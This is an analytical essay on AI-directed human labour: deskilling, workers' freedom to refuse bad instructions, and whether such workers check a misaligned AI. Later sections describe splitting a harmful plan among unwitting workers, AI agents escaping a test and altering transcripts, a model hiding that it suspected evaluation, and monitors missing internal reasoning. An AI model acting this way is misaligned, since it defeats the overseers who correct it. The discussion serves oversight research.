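Using AI can have a levelling effect, in which a novice with the system performs about as well as an expert, or a multiplier effect, in which experts gain more than novices. Experience may also matter as much as before. Crowston and Bolici expect levelling when the input is ready-made and the output is easy to judge and needs little editing. They expect experts to benefit more when someone has to frame the question well or correct the answer. Alvarez's job fits the conditions for levelling, and he felt that anyone could now do it.

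They compared the model with twelve studies of AI at work. They classed seven as deskilling, four as maintaining skill, and one as upskilling, although the deskilling effect was not statistically significant in all seven. In the upskilling study, 40 agents sold credit cards to 3,144 potential customers. For half the agents, an AI system made the first call and passed them only the people who seemed interested. These agents sold more. The best of them were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the worst, because they wrote better scripts and could answer questions nobody had trained them for.

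Software chose whom to call in both jobs, but bill collecting lost much of its skill while sales came to need more. The difference was in the work the employer left for people. The bill collectors got more accounts and less time for each. The sales agents got better prospects and handled the hardest part of the conversation alone. An employer can therefore direct whom a worker deals with, and in what order, without taking the skill out of the job. But the sales agents presumably never spoke to the people the software rejected, so they could not have told whether it was rejecting good customers.

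The best-known of the twelve studies followed 5,179 customer-support agents whose software suggested relevant documents during chats. They resolved 14% more issues an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, and the most skilled hardly at all. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who conducted the study, suggested that the software was spreading the best agents' methods. Crowston and Bolici call the same result deskilling, because an agent now needs less skill to perform well. The two readings are compatible, since agents may become more skilled even if the job demands less skill.

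It is harder to establish whether they do acquire more. Crowston and Bolici leave open whether novices learn to do the task unaided or no longer need to learn it. What call-centre agents do during AI outages is useful evidence on this question. There are some signs that software can teach. Crowston and Bolici cite a system that improved novices' skills by explaining its advice and showing how experts organise their knowledge. In another of their cases, an AI coach advised sales agents on their calls, and the weakest agents improved only after it gave them fewer suggestions at a time. A headset that gives a new command every few seconds and never explains any of them is poorly designed for teaching.

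### AI that extends expertise

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) offer the most ambitious version of the hopeful view. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They think AI suits this purpose because it can help with judgement, whereas older software could only follow fixed rules. AI can also be useful as an adviser without being nearly infallible, as it would have to be if it acted alone.

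Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the idea with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The Automator watches through a camera on the worker's hard hat and directs the repair, so that an untrained person can do it. The Assistant recommends tests to a trained mechanic and sets practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for a pilot. Liftoff teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone yet knows how to do. Acemoglu's group considers Liftoff clearly pro-worker and the Assistant mostly so. They agree with Braverman about tightly directed work, saying that the Automator is ultimately meant to deskill the job and make the technician little more than its eyes and hands.

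Their optimism depends on several conditions. The tool must require expertise that the worker has or is acquiring, and ideally make possible tasks that nobody could do before. The worker must also be able to correct it, as engineers can with an AI assistant from the electrical company Schneider Electric that drafts maintenance reports. Creating jobs is not enough to meet these conditions. Amazon created more than 1.5 million between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, but the economists see these largely as more work of a familiar kind, because people can learn it quickly. They also doubt that the market will produce enough pro-worker AI without policy changes.

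One of their examples is much closer to directed work. Empowerment Companion gives cleaners prompts for each task, shows them videos on problems such as a stubborn grease stain, checks the result by camera and sends them back if something is wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it potentially pro-worker because its designers meant it to build autonomy and confidence. They don't consider Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers, pro-worker, though they guess that its technology is not very different. They acknowledge that an employer might make more money by using Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. Whether cleaners get to learn from the prompts may therefore depend on a choice their employer can reverse at any time.

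*The impact of artificial intelligence on the nature and quality of jobs*, a review by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, supports the economists' distinction. It found that algorithmic management tends to harm jobs more when it tells workers what to do than when it supports them.

The economist Joshua Gans objects to their definition in *wtf is pro worker ai*. He points out that expertise earns a premium partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability also makes it less valuable. Education does the same, and people don't generally consider universal literacy bad for workers. His objection matters even more for human checks, because a technology's effect on the price of expertise is separate from its effect on the number of competent checkers. A tool that really taught a thousand novices to diagnose an engine might lower expert mechanics' pay, but it would also add a thousand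 people who could notice a bad diagnosis.

### Doing the task and checking the director

Most of the gains in these studies are in doing the task, and checking the AI that directs it may require different knowledge. Suppose a support agent's software recommends a refund procedure that the company withdrew last month. The 34% improvement shows that novices solve more problems with the software's help, but not that they would notice this mistake. To catch it, an agent would need to know that the policy had changed, or why the old procedure existed and why that reason no longer holds.

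A novice who has learned what is normal entirely from software has nothing to compare the software with, which was Zuboff's worry about the bank's new staff. If the software makes the same mistake every time, she will learn the mistake as part of the job. Her d′ for that kind of fault could be close to zero even if the rest of her work is excellent.

Defenders of directed work have a partial answer, which is that doing a job and checking it take some of the same skills. In one of Crowston and Bolici's studies, more experienced medical-records staff were quicker to rule out wrong codes that the AI had suggested. A novice who learns the job from software may check the software's work imperfectly, but will probably do better than someone who knows nothing about the job. Workers who deviate from software also often make results worse, so some of the objections they stop making had little value.

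Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A newcomer who spends a year on the headset may be more skilled than on her first day and still have learned less than she would have by planning her own routes.

An experiment could test which of the two views is right. A warehouse would randomly assign newcomers to plan their own routes, to follow a headset that only gives commands, or to follow one that also gives reasons and shows the whole order. After a year, all three groups would judge the same mixture of sound and faulty routes, with the same information and no help from the software. If both headset groups had a clearly lower d′ than the planners, following instructions would itself be the problem, as in the deskilling argument. If both matched the planners, that argument would be wrong, at least for this kind of work. If only the group given reasons matched the planners,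 employers could direct people without making them worse at checking, as long as they explained the instructions. The test would have to include faults the headset had made all year, since its trainees are most likely to accept those as normal.

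## The view that workers lose the freedom to refuse rather than the skill to notice

Workers in the warehouse experiment proposed above lose no pay for calling a route faulty, but on a real shift they might. Many sociologists of work think that directed workers often see that an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway, because they would lose time, money or the job by refusing. If so, workers can still notice and judge a fault, and the check fails at the next step, when they have to refuse the instruction.

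Unlike the deskilling argument, this view predicts that workers who object less can still tell faulty instructions from sound ones. If her employer starts to penalise objections, the worker with a d′ of 1.68, who objected to 80% of faulty instructions, may speak up only when she is almost certain. She might then object to 20% of faulty instructions and 0.6% of sound ones, but her d′ would still be 1.68. If the employer drops the penalty, she should soon catch as many faults as before. Someone who had lost the skill would also object more often, but many of the extra objections would be to sound instructions.

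Her choice can be written as a simple rule. She refuses when

p × b > c

where p is her confidence that the instruction is faulty, b is what stopping the fault is worth to her, and c is what refusing will cost her. Training raises p. It won't help much if the harm falls on a stranger and b is small, or if c is her job. People may also obey out of deference to authority, as psychologists' obedience experiments suggest, but the view needs only the cost.

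### How employers make refusal costly

The economist Richard Edwards explained in *Contested Terrain* (1979) why employers want this kind of control. An employer buys a worker's time but needs work, and the two sides struggle every day over how much work gets done in an hour. To get the work they need, employers have to direct workers, evaluate what they do, and discipline those who fall short. In small firms the boss did this in person. Later firms built some of the control into machinery, such as the assembly line, and some into written rules and career ladders.

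Software that only gives instructions leaves people fairly free to ignore them. A driver can ignore an app's route if nobody compares it with the road she took. She loses that freedom once the software records where she went and a person or program acts on the record.

Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin applied Edwards's scheme to software in *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a review of earlier research. In their account, employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting their options and recommending actions, to evaluate them by recording and rating them, and to discipline them by rewarding some and replacing others. A foreman on an assembly line had to see who was falling behind, but software can measure every worker continuously and penalise one within seconds, often by a method the worker can't inspect.

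Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) shows how common such penalties are among people who work through online platforms, from software developers to teachers. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority received almost 4,000 survey responses in 15 EU countries. More than 40% of the workers said that substandard work brought a warning, and between 20% and 27% said that their platform would suspend or remove them at once. About a third faced no such sanctions. These figures cover penalties for poor results, so they don't measure how often platforms punish a refusal. But a worker whose next job depends on a client's rating has good reason to deliver what the client asked for, even if the request is a mistake.

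The same survey found that skill gave people little protection. More than half of the software developers and AI services workers were under the most intensive regime, which combines heavy surveillance, rankings, sanctions and little choice of task. They are probably as able as anyone to spot a bad instruction in their own field. This is some evidence that people can have the skill to notice a bad instruction without the freedom to refuse it, though many of these workers are freelancers and all of them work remotely.

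### Consent without threats

People comply out of fear, but also because work can become a game they want to win. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) retells how the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked as a machine operator in an American factory in the 1970s, explained why he and his colleagues worked so hard. The operators earned a bonus for beating a quota and made a game of it, which they called "making out". Burawoy worked hard because he wanted to win. Nobody forced him to, and he thought the extra money couldn't explain his effort. But players can't dispute the rules of a game while playing it, so the operators' enthusiasm also committed them to the quota, and their employer got more work out of them.

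The operators also kept secrets from management. According to Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), they would not report more than 140% of the quota because they expected managers to raise it if they did.

Lindsey Cameron of the Wharton business school found something similar in a seven-year qualitative study of ride-hailing. She told Knowledge at Wharton that a driver may complete a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions offer a small but real choice. Some drivers follow every suggestion, hoping it will pay. Others turn the app off and on, move to busier areas, or decline several rides in a row to push up the price. Both groups feel they have some control and stay online, which is what the company wants. Cameron calls this a "good bad job" because most drivers like the work or prefer it to their alternatives, which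 hides what is wrong with it.

Burawoy's account of consent fits poorly with the claim that workers see the fault and comply. The operators he studied had mostly stopped questioning the quota, rather than deciding each day to put up with it. A right to refuse won't help a driver much if she is absorbed in beating the app, and she may not notice faults that don't affect her score.

### What warehouse workers and drivers report

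The most detailed recent study of closely directed work is about Amazon's American warehouses. Between 2020 and 2022, Cheon followed three online communities run by the workers, collected the 2,500 most-discussed posts from each, and interviewed 16 members by video. The interviewees came from 16 warehouses in 12 states, had worked there for six months to five years, and included no managers. Many other people declined to be interviewed, often because of confidentiality agreements with Amazon, and Cheon did not observe the warehouses herself.

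Amazon's software measures how many items each person handles in an hour. New pickers had to handle more than 200, and 420 at peak season. The software also measures the time between scans. After a few minutes without a scan, it records "time off task", which the worker has to explain. One worker said more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal.

The workers knew that these records were often wrong. Scanners logged them out in the middle of a job. When a conveyor broke down, the delay counted against the people waiting for it. The software once recorded a woman as on a break for an hour while she was working. She got the record corrected because she was on good terms with her managers. Another worker said that managers sometimes believed him and sometimes gave him a warning for something that was not his fault.

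So these workers could detect an error but needed a manager's goodwill to get it corrected. But they mostly detected errors in the records of their own work, which are easier to detect than bad instructions because workers know, for example, whether they have just spent an hour on a break. The clearest complaint about instructions came from a picker who said that the computer's instructions made people keep repeating the same trips back and forth unless they used tricks.

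Drivers face a more direct choice. In *Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place*, the sociologist Enriquez (2023) describes a hypothetical driver for Uber or Amazon Flex, based on several years of interviews with workers. The app sends the driver down a road she knows is hazardous. If she leaves the route, she may get a warning, and enough warnings will get her fired. If she follows it, the repair bill may be higher than her pay for the trip. There is often no human manager to ask. Enriquez writes that most workers under such systems "lose their jobs for failing to obey" optimised instructions. She presumably means most of those who lose their jobs, not most of those who disobey, and she gives no figures for either.

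Interviews have a deeper limitation as evidence for this view because people can describe the faults they noticed and went along with, but not the ones they missed. A worker who missed nine hidden mistakes and reluctantly went along with an obvious one would sound just like a worker who notices everything but is afraid to speak up. The Amazon study shows that workers sometimes lack the freedom to correct a fault they have noticed, but it can't show that their ability to notice faults is intact.

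### When only disagreement needs a defence

An employer can also penalize refusal without dismissing anyone. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each. Six were doctors who used software as a tool, five were bank staff whose software approved or rejected loans, and five had software that acted as a kind of manager. The last five were two crew members at a chain, a supply chain analyst, a recruiting director and a marketing manager.

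The doctors' programs only gave advice, and the doctors treated overriding them as a normal part of the job. In the managed group, people presumed that the software was right. The recruiting director said that once its recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Following the recommendation required almost no explanation. So c is above zero even without a formal penalty, because anyone who disagrees has to spend time and credibility making the case to colleagues.

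Lee and colleagues describe this as coordination turning into compliance. Staff used to sort out their work by talking to managers and each other, and could ask for an exception or learn why something was done a certain way. The software left them fewer chances to have these conversations, which one crew member missed. No single assignment looked wrong to him, but he was bothered by the pattern of one colleague being "always, always at the bar", and he could not find out whether the software put the fastest people there.

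Losing the freedom to refuse could also cause workers to lose the skill to notice a bad instruction. People who can't change an instruction have less reason to ask about it, and those who never ask don't learn what would make it wrong. If a firm restored the right to refuse after ten years, its staff might no longer know when to use it.

The supply chain analyst gave the employer's side. When people ignore the software, he said, "it breaks everything for everyone else". Someone who sees only her own station may take a sound instruction for a bad one because she doesn't know what it is for. The deterrents to refusing therefore partly protect other people from mistaken refusals, and an employer who removed them all might get more mistaken objections as well as more valid ones.

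The study has only five people in its managed group, and its main finding follows partly from its definition of a manager. Lee and colleagues counted a program that made recommendations as a manager if the organisation expected staff to follow it and staff had to justify departing from it, so they were bound to find that departures needed justification. The interviews are better evidence of what working under such a program is like, and of how ordinary the pressure can be, than of how common that pressure is.

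### Taking the blame for the software

The bank staff had a different problem. Their software decided on the loans, and they had to explain its decisions to customers without knowing how it had reached them. Two of them described applicants who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster, which the software seemed not to have taken into account. These cases are among the best examples of workers who can judge a decision but not correct it. The two had relevant experience and had noticed a possible fault, but the program gave them few ways to enter the missing facts or change the result.

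Lee and colleagues call this an asymmetry between accountability and authority. It resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly protect the technology by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but a light in the control room made the operators think it was shut. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Many accounts nevertheless attribute the accident to operator error.

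Expecting blame doesn't by itself explain why people comply. A loan officer who expects to take the blame for a bad rejection has a reason to fight it. She will give in if she has no way to fight it, or if overriding the software is riskier than complying. If she follows the software and is wrong, she can at least point to the instruction, a defense she loses by overriding it.

Blaming the person nearest to a failure can also keep a software fault hidden. The organisation then has less reason to examine the software, and the next worker will get the same instruction.

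### Staying within 1% of a prediction

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth involves a much more explicit penalty. Its subsidiary naviHealth has a program, nH Predict, that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor said. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, takes this from the health news outlet STAT.

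If the report is accurate, the target left almost no room for judgement. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If naviHealth applied the target to a coordinator's average, she could still give one patient two more days, but only by cutting a total of two days from others' stays. A coordinator could in principle treat the program's estimate as advice, but the target turns it into an instruction. An employer can therefore turn people who use a tool into directed workers without changing the software.

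Whether the staff felt free to object would also have mattered a great deal, because patients seldom did. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed against a denial, and that about 90% of those who appealed won. The 90% figure isn't the program's error rate, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if both figures are right, appeals reversed fewer than two denials in a thousand, and naviHealth's own staff were the only check for nearly all the other patients.

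The case has not yet gone to trial. The plaintiffs, who include the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, sued in November 2023. The judge dismissed several of their claims and let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on UnitedHealth's statement to its members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

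The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that dispute for later but requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. These could show whether anyone suffered for departing from the projection. In August the two sides were still arguing about the company's late attempt to add a defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case is expected to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Until then, the evidence for the 1% target is a press report based on internal documents, and no court has found that the target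 caused any patient to lose care or any employee to lose a job.

### What the European surveys add

Interviews and lawsuits can't show how widespread the loss of freedom is. Using the AIM-WORK survey of EU workers, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that algorithmic management is associated with less autonomy, less chance to take breaks and more stress. The link with lost discretion was strongest where software directed how people did their tasks and how fast they worked. People subject to several such practices at once tended to be worse off.

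The strongest association can still be weak. In their first analysis of the same survey, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.04 between algorithmic direction and autonomy, so direction accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in autonomy. Their measure gives automatic rotas about as much weight as automatic instructions, so it may understate the effect on people like the picker with the headset. Only 10% of EU workers said they had to follow automated instructions, and 5% said a device set their pace.

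The survey can't show that the software caused the loss of discretion. It questioned people only once, so nobody knows how much discretion they had before the software arrived. Employers probably introduce the software first in jobs where workers already make few decisions. The same person also answered both sets of questions, and someone who is unhappy at work may answer both negatively. The questions also overlap in meaning, since a worker who says that he must follow instructions from a device has nearly said that he lacks discretion. A better study would question the same people before and after their employer introduced the software, and compare them with similar people whose employer did not.

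*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), which also uses AIM-WORK, finds the harmful associations almost entirely in central and eastern Europe. It attributes this to labour market institutions, such as the rules and bargaining arrangements that limit what employers can do. The regional difference fits the idea that workers' freedom depends more on how employers use the software, and on the limits they face, than on the software itself. If software took away discretion by its nature, it should do so in the west too. This isn't proof, because the two regions also differ in other ways, including the kinds of work people do.

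### Whether a workaround counts as a check

One objection is that directed workers often disobey. Cheon and Erickson found that pickers given a badly spread-out route would log out of the scanner for five minutes so that the software would give it to someone else. One worker printed shelf and item barcodes and scanned them without walking to each shelf. Another scanned the same book ten times in a row and then shelved all ten copies together. The crew member in Lee's study said that he and his colleagues followed the software for a while after each inspection and then went back to what they preferred.

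People who can do this have kept some freedom. They also understand the software quite well, which counts against the more pessimistic versions of the deskilling argument. But workers use many of the tricks to raise their rate or get a slightly longer break, rather than to deal with faulty instructions, and Cheon and Erickson point out that most of the tricks serve the company's goal of fast work. They also found very little collective action, although people did share tricks online.

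When a worker does use a trick to avoid a bad instruction, the fault usually remains.

| What the worker does | What the employer can see | What probably happens to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Logs out to get rid of a bad route | A short gap, then a good rate | Another picker gets the route |
| Scans printed barcodes in one place | Very fast picking | The software keeps planning needless trips |
| Leaves the app's route to avoid a hazardous road | A deviation, which may bring a warning | The next driver gets the same road |
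| Goes back to the crew's own way of dividing the work | Disobedience, if an inspector calls | The software assigns the work as before |

A human check, in the sense used here, requires someone to listen to the worker. The driver who avoids the hazardous road and the baristas who declined to heat the eggs each stopped one instance of the fault, which has some value, especially if the harm would have been serious. The picker who logs out only passes the fault on to someone else.

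Some workarounds leave the employer worse informed than if the worker had simply obeyed. A picker who walks back and forth as directed records a slow time, which might lead someone to look at the route, but one who scans printed barcodes instead records an excellent time on the same route. An engineer who studied the records would conclude that the route was fine, and a program trained on them would rate it the same way. Managers can add to the problem. One worker told Cheon that managers sometimes hid hours in the system to improve their own figures.

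Like Burawoy's operators, these workers have good reasons to keep quiet. If Amazon learned of a loophole, it could close it. A worker who reports a bad route may also have to admit how she has been avoiding it. Employers who want to hear about faults would have to let workers report a workaround without losing it or being punished for it.

The crew at the chain barely hid that they had abandoned the software's assignments, and whoever came to check could see it. The visitor might have asked whether the assignments were any good but, according to the crew member, nagged them to follow the system instead.

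## The dispute over whether directed workers are a real check on AI

When the crew at the chain ignored their software, the worst likely result was a badly staffed bar. Workers' freedom to ignore instructions could matter far more if an AI system were pursuing a harmful goal, either because its training had gone wrong or because someone had given it that goal. An AI can write emails, move money and break into computers by itself, but until capable robots are common, it needs people for every physical step of a plan. Each of those people could notice something wrong and stop.

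On this view, directed workers are a safeguard that nobody had to design, and anything that makes them less able to notice or refuse harmful work weakens that safeguard. Sceptics reply that workers see too little of a plan to stop it, that others will replace the few who refuse, and that trained overseers and automated monitors are better placed to check AI. Nobody seems to have tested either view with real workers and a harmful plan made by an AI, so both sides argue mainly from how such a plan would have to work.

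### AI direction before robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a future in which the dispute would matter a great deal. They expect AI to automate thinking before physical work, partly because there is much more data on how people do thinking tasks. They call the stage in between AI-directed human labour. Many people do manual work at this stage because their thinking is no longer useful to employers. They wear phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches each worker and gives advice in real time. The AI also uses the recordings to improve whole factories, and it coordinates many people on one project by changing the plan as they work.

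AI-directed work needs better AI but not better robots, so it could spread quickly, though Davidson and Hadshar say regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace. They note that people might lose some freedom, and they don't claim this kind of work would be good.

They estimate that physical output might rise about tenfold:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, which they round to 10

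The figure for better workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Only about one worker in 740 is that good, so the estimate assumes that AI direction could bring nearly everyone up to that level. Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. The last figure, 2, is for office workers who move into manual jobs, and Davidson and Hadshar offer no data for it.

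The lower figures give 1.6 × 1.7 × 2, or about 5, and the higher figures give 1.9 × 3.7 × 2, or about 14. Multiplying the factors may also count some gains twice, since the best firms may do well partly because they hire the best workers. Doubling the number of workers won't double output if they share the same machines. In a standard economic model where labour accounts for 60% of output, doubling the workforce alone raises output by only 52%, which would reduce the total from 12 to about 9. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a "rough research note". But even a fivefold gain would give employers and governments a strong reason to put manual workers under AI direction.

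The note says that many routes to an AI takeover go through AI control of new physical infrastructure, and at this stage people would still be building much of it. It doesn't discuss whether those workers could stop an AI.

Many weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose a harmful plan needs 40 workers, and each has a 5% chance of noticing the fault, judging it wrong, reporting it and being heeded. The chance that at least one of them stops the plan is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If close direction cut each worker's chance to 1%, the combined chance would fall to 33%. The calculation assumes that the workers' chances are independent and that one successful check ends the plan.

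### Institutions that need people's labour

Workers may also restrain institutions without refusing any particular instruction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and fairly content.

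The clearest example Kulveit and colleagues give is a state's security forces. Even totalitarian states need people to staff these forces. A government can't treat its soldiers and police, or the people they come from, too badly, because the soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. If AI systems obeyed more readily than people, a government that replaced its forces with AI would lose this restraint. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a state that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens because it needs little tax from them. Experimenters have begun to test whether AI systems do obey more readily than people.

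Their paper is mainly about AI that replaces people, whereas directed workers keep their jobs. A firm that directs 10,000 pickers by headset still needs them, and they can strike. But it no longer relies on their judgement, which officials use to soften bad rules and officers use to decline orders. A government that directed its police by headset and checked their compliance by camera would still depend on people, but it might lose much of the restraint they provide.

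Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and workers to invest less in any skill that AI looks likely to replace. This would be a particular problem in Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, where everyone can see robots coming. Few employers would pay to teach a picker to judge routes if they expected to replace him in three years.

Institutions could also drift away from people's interests even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Workers might then have no faulty instruction to refuse, and their main source of influence would be that employers still needed them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. People whose labour is still necessary could interrupt that progress by striking, but they would have much less power to do so once robots could replace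 them.

### Splitting a plan so that nobody sees the harm

One argument against relying on workers to check AI is that each of them might see only a small part of what it is doing. Suppose an AI system tries to run copies of itself on computers that its developer doesn't know about. A letting agent rents it a small industrial unit, an electrician fits extra sockets, a courier delivers some sealed boxes, and a technician installs the machines. Each of them has done the same job for ordinary customers, and none of them sees the full combination of jobs that makes the plan harmful.

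Splitting a plan into smaller tasks involves more people but gives each of them less to notice. If 200 workers each have one chance in a thousand of stopping the plan, the chance that at least one does is only 18%, compared with 87% for the 40 workers above. The workers' decisions may also not be independent, because one good cover story can satisfy everyone who hears it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for people whose job is to oversee AI. Signs of trouble may appear only in aggregate or be scattered across parts of a system, and oversight is less effective when the relevant facts are fragmented or arrive late. An overseer can at least ask for the missing records, which the courier has no reason to do.

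But splitting up the work also creates a risk of exposure. Some steps bring the pieces together, and the technician who sees a room full of expensive computers might wonder why nobody from the company ever visits. Each extra worker is also another person who might talk. The Amazon workers in Cheon and Erickson's study shared tricks in online groups, and people who do that could also compare strange instructions. An employer or an AI could prevent much of this by keeping workers apart, but doing so might itself look suspicious.

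### When someone else will do it

A worker who sees the harm and refuses the job may only delay it. The software can offer the job to someone else, much as Amazon's software reassigned the bad routes that pickers escaped by logging out. Suppose nine people in ten would refuse an instruction. If the software can ask ten people in turn, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A refusal therefore stops a plan only if nobody else will take the job, or if the worker also reports the plan to someone with the power to act.

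AI direction could make workers easier to replace. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that people may become more interchangeable when an AI guides their physical movements, since a newcomer can then do nearly as well as a veteran. Office workers who move into manual jobs would add to the supply of replacements. They also think manual wages might rise, at least if demand for workers outran supply. Manual workers could then have enough power as a group for a strike to work, even though a worker who refused alone could easily be replaced.

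Other plans need no workers, so workers cannot check them. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did it entirely by computer, so no courier or electrician had a chance to object.

### Overseers, auditors and monitors

If workers see too little to check an AI, their employer can appoint overseers who see more. Gaube and colleagues say an organisation has to set up human oversight of AI deliberately, by assigning people to it, training them and giving them authority. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from psychology, computer science, law and other fields. They list five preconditions for successful oversight, and a directed worker and a dedicated overseer compare on these roughly as follows.

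| Precondition | A picker with a headset | A dedicated overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The right information is available | Sees the goods, but gets one instruction at a time | Can see all the instructions, if the employer shares them |
| The person detects the warning signs | Has little attention to spare | Has time to look, but attention fades during long monitoring |
| The person interprets them correctly | May know the job but not the reasons for the plan | Has training, but may lose expertise if AI does the work |
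| The person is able to act | Can stop moving, at some risk to the job | Can have the authority to halt the system |
| An effective intervention is available | Can usually stop only one step | Can stop the whole plan, if the system isn't too fast |

An overseer's advantage is greatest when a plan is split among several workers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseeing single outputs as they appear from overseeing patterns over days or weeks. Someone looking for patterns could connect the rent, the electrical work and the computer purchases, and ask who had approved them.

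But the advantage depends on how the employer organises the job. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward overseers for accepting AI output quickly. In a hiring case they worked through, two people had the same oversight duty, and each might have left it to the other. They also warn that overseers without real power give an illusion of control and take the blame for failures.

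The job can be unpleasant too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues describe four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look where the AI was likely to be wrong, which required some insight into its strengths and weaknesses. This was a small study of an artificial task, but the pickers would recognize the time pressure.

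Outside auditors don't have to meet the employer's targets, but they may depend on the employer for information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, assesses part of the AI developer Anthropic's own account of its risks. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could see only what the company had chosen to write down. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove any passage, though it removed nothing. METR expects the terms of future reviews to be different.

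Automated monitors can read far more than any person can. Some read what a model writes, including the reasoning it produces before it acts. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitor of this kind would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. He also reports that investigators found transcripts the agents had altered, which is a problem for any check that relies on a system's own records.

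Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also catch less as models improve, because more of the model's thinking may happen internally without appearing in its text (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's team at Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team is working on monitors that inspect the model's internal activity directly.

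*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which uses two copies of the model. The first turns the numbers that make up the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from it. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. Anthropic used the tool when testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could help recover the numbers and still mislead a human reader.

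According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is a strong reason to keep other checks, at least for now.

Workers could help overseers and monitors even if they rarely stopped a plan themselves. The technician knows that the computers exist, regardless of what is in the purchase records. Gaube and colleagues allow the same person to do a task and oversee it, as when a radiologist overrides a program's reading of one scan and also reports a pattern of mistakes. An employer could give pickers and technicians a similar role by asking them to report what they see to someone who can compare the reports, so they wouldn't need to work out the plan themselves.

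### How near robots are to replacing human hands

The argument for workers as a check loses its force once robots can do the physical work. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

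A 96% success rate is good enough for some jobs but not others. At 200 items an hour, about what Amazon asked of new pickers, a robot would leave eight failures an hour for someone to fix. If a job took 20 such steps and the robot couldn't retry any, it would complete the job only 44% of the time. Robots therefore seem close to taking over some repetitive work in prepared surroundings, but further from taking over varied work such as the electrician's.

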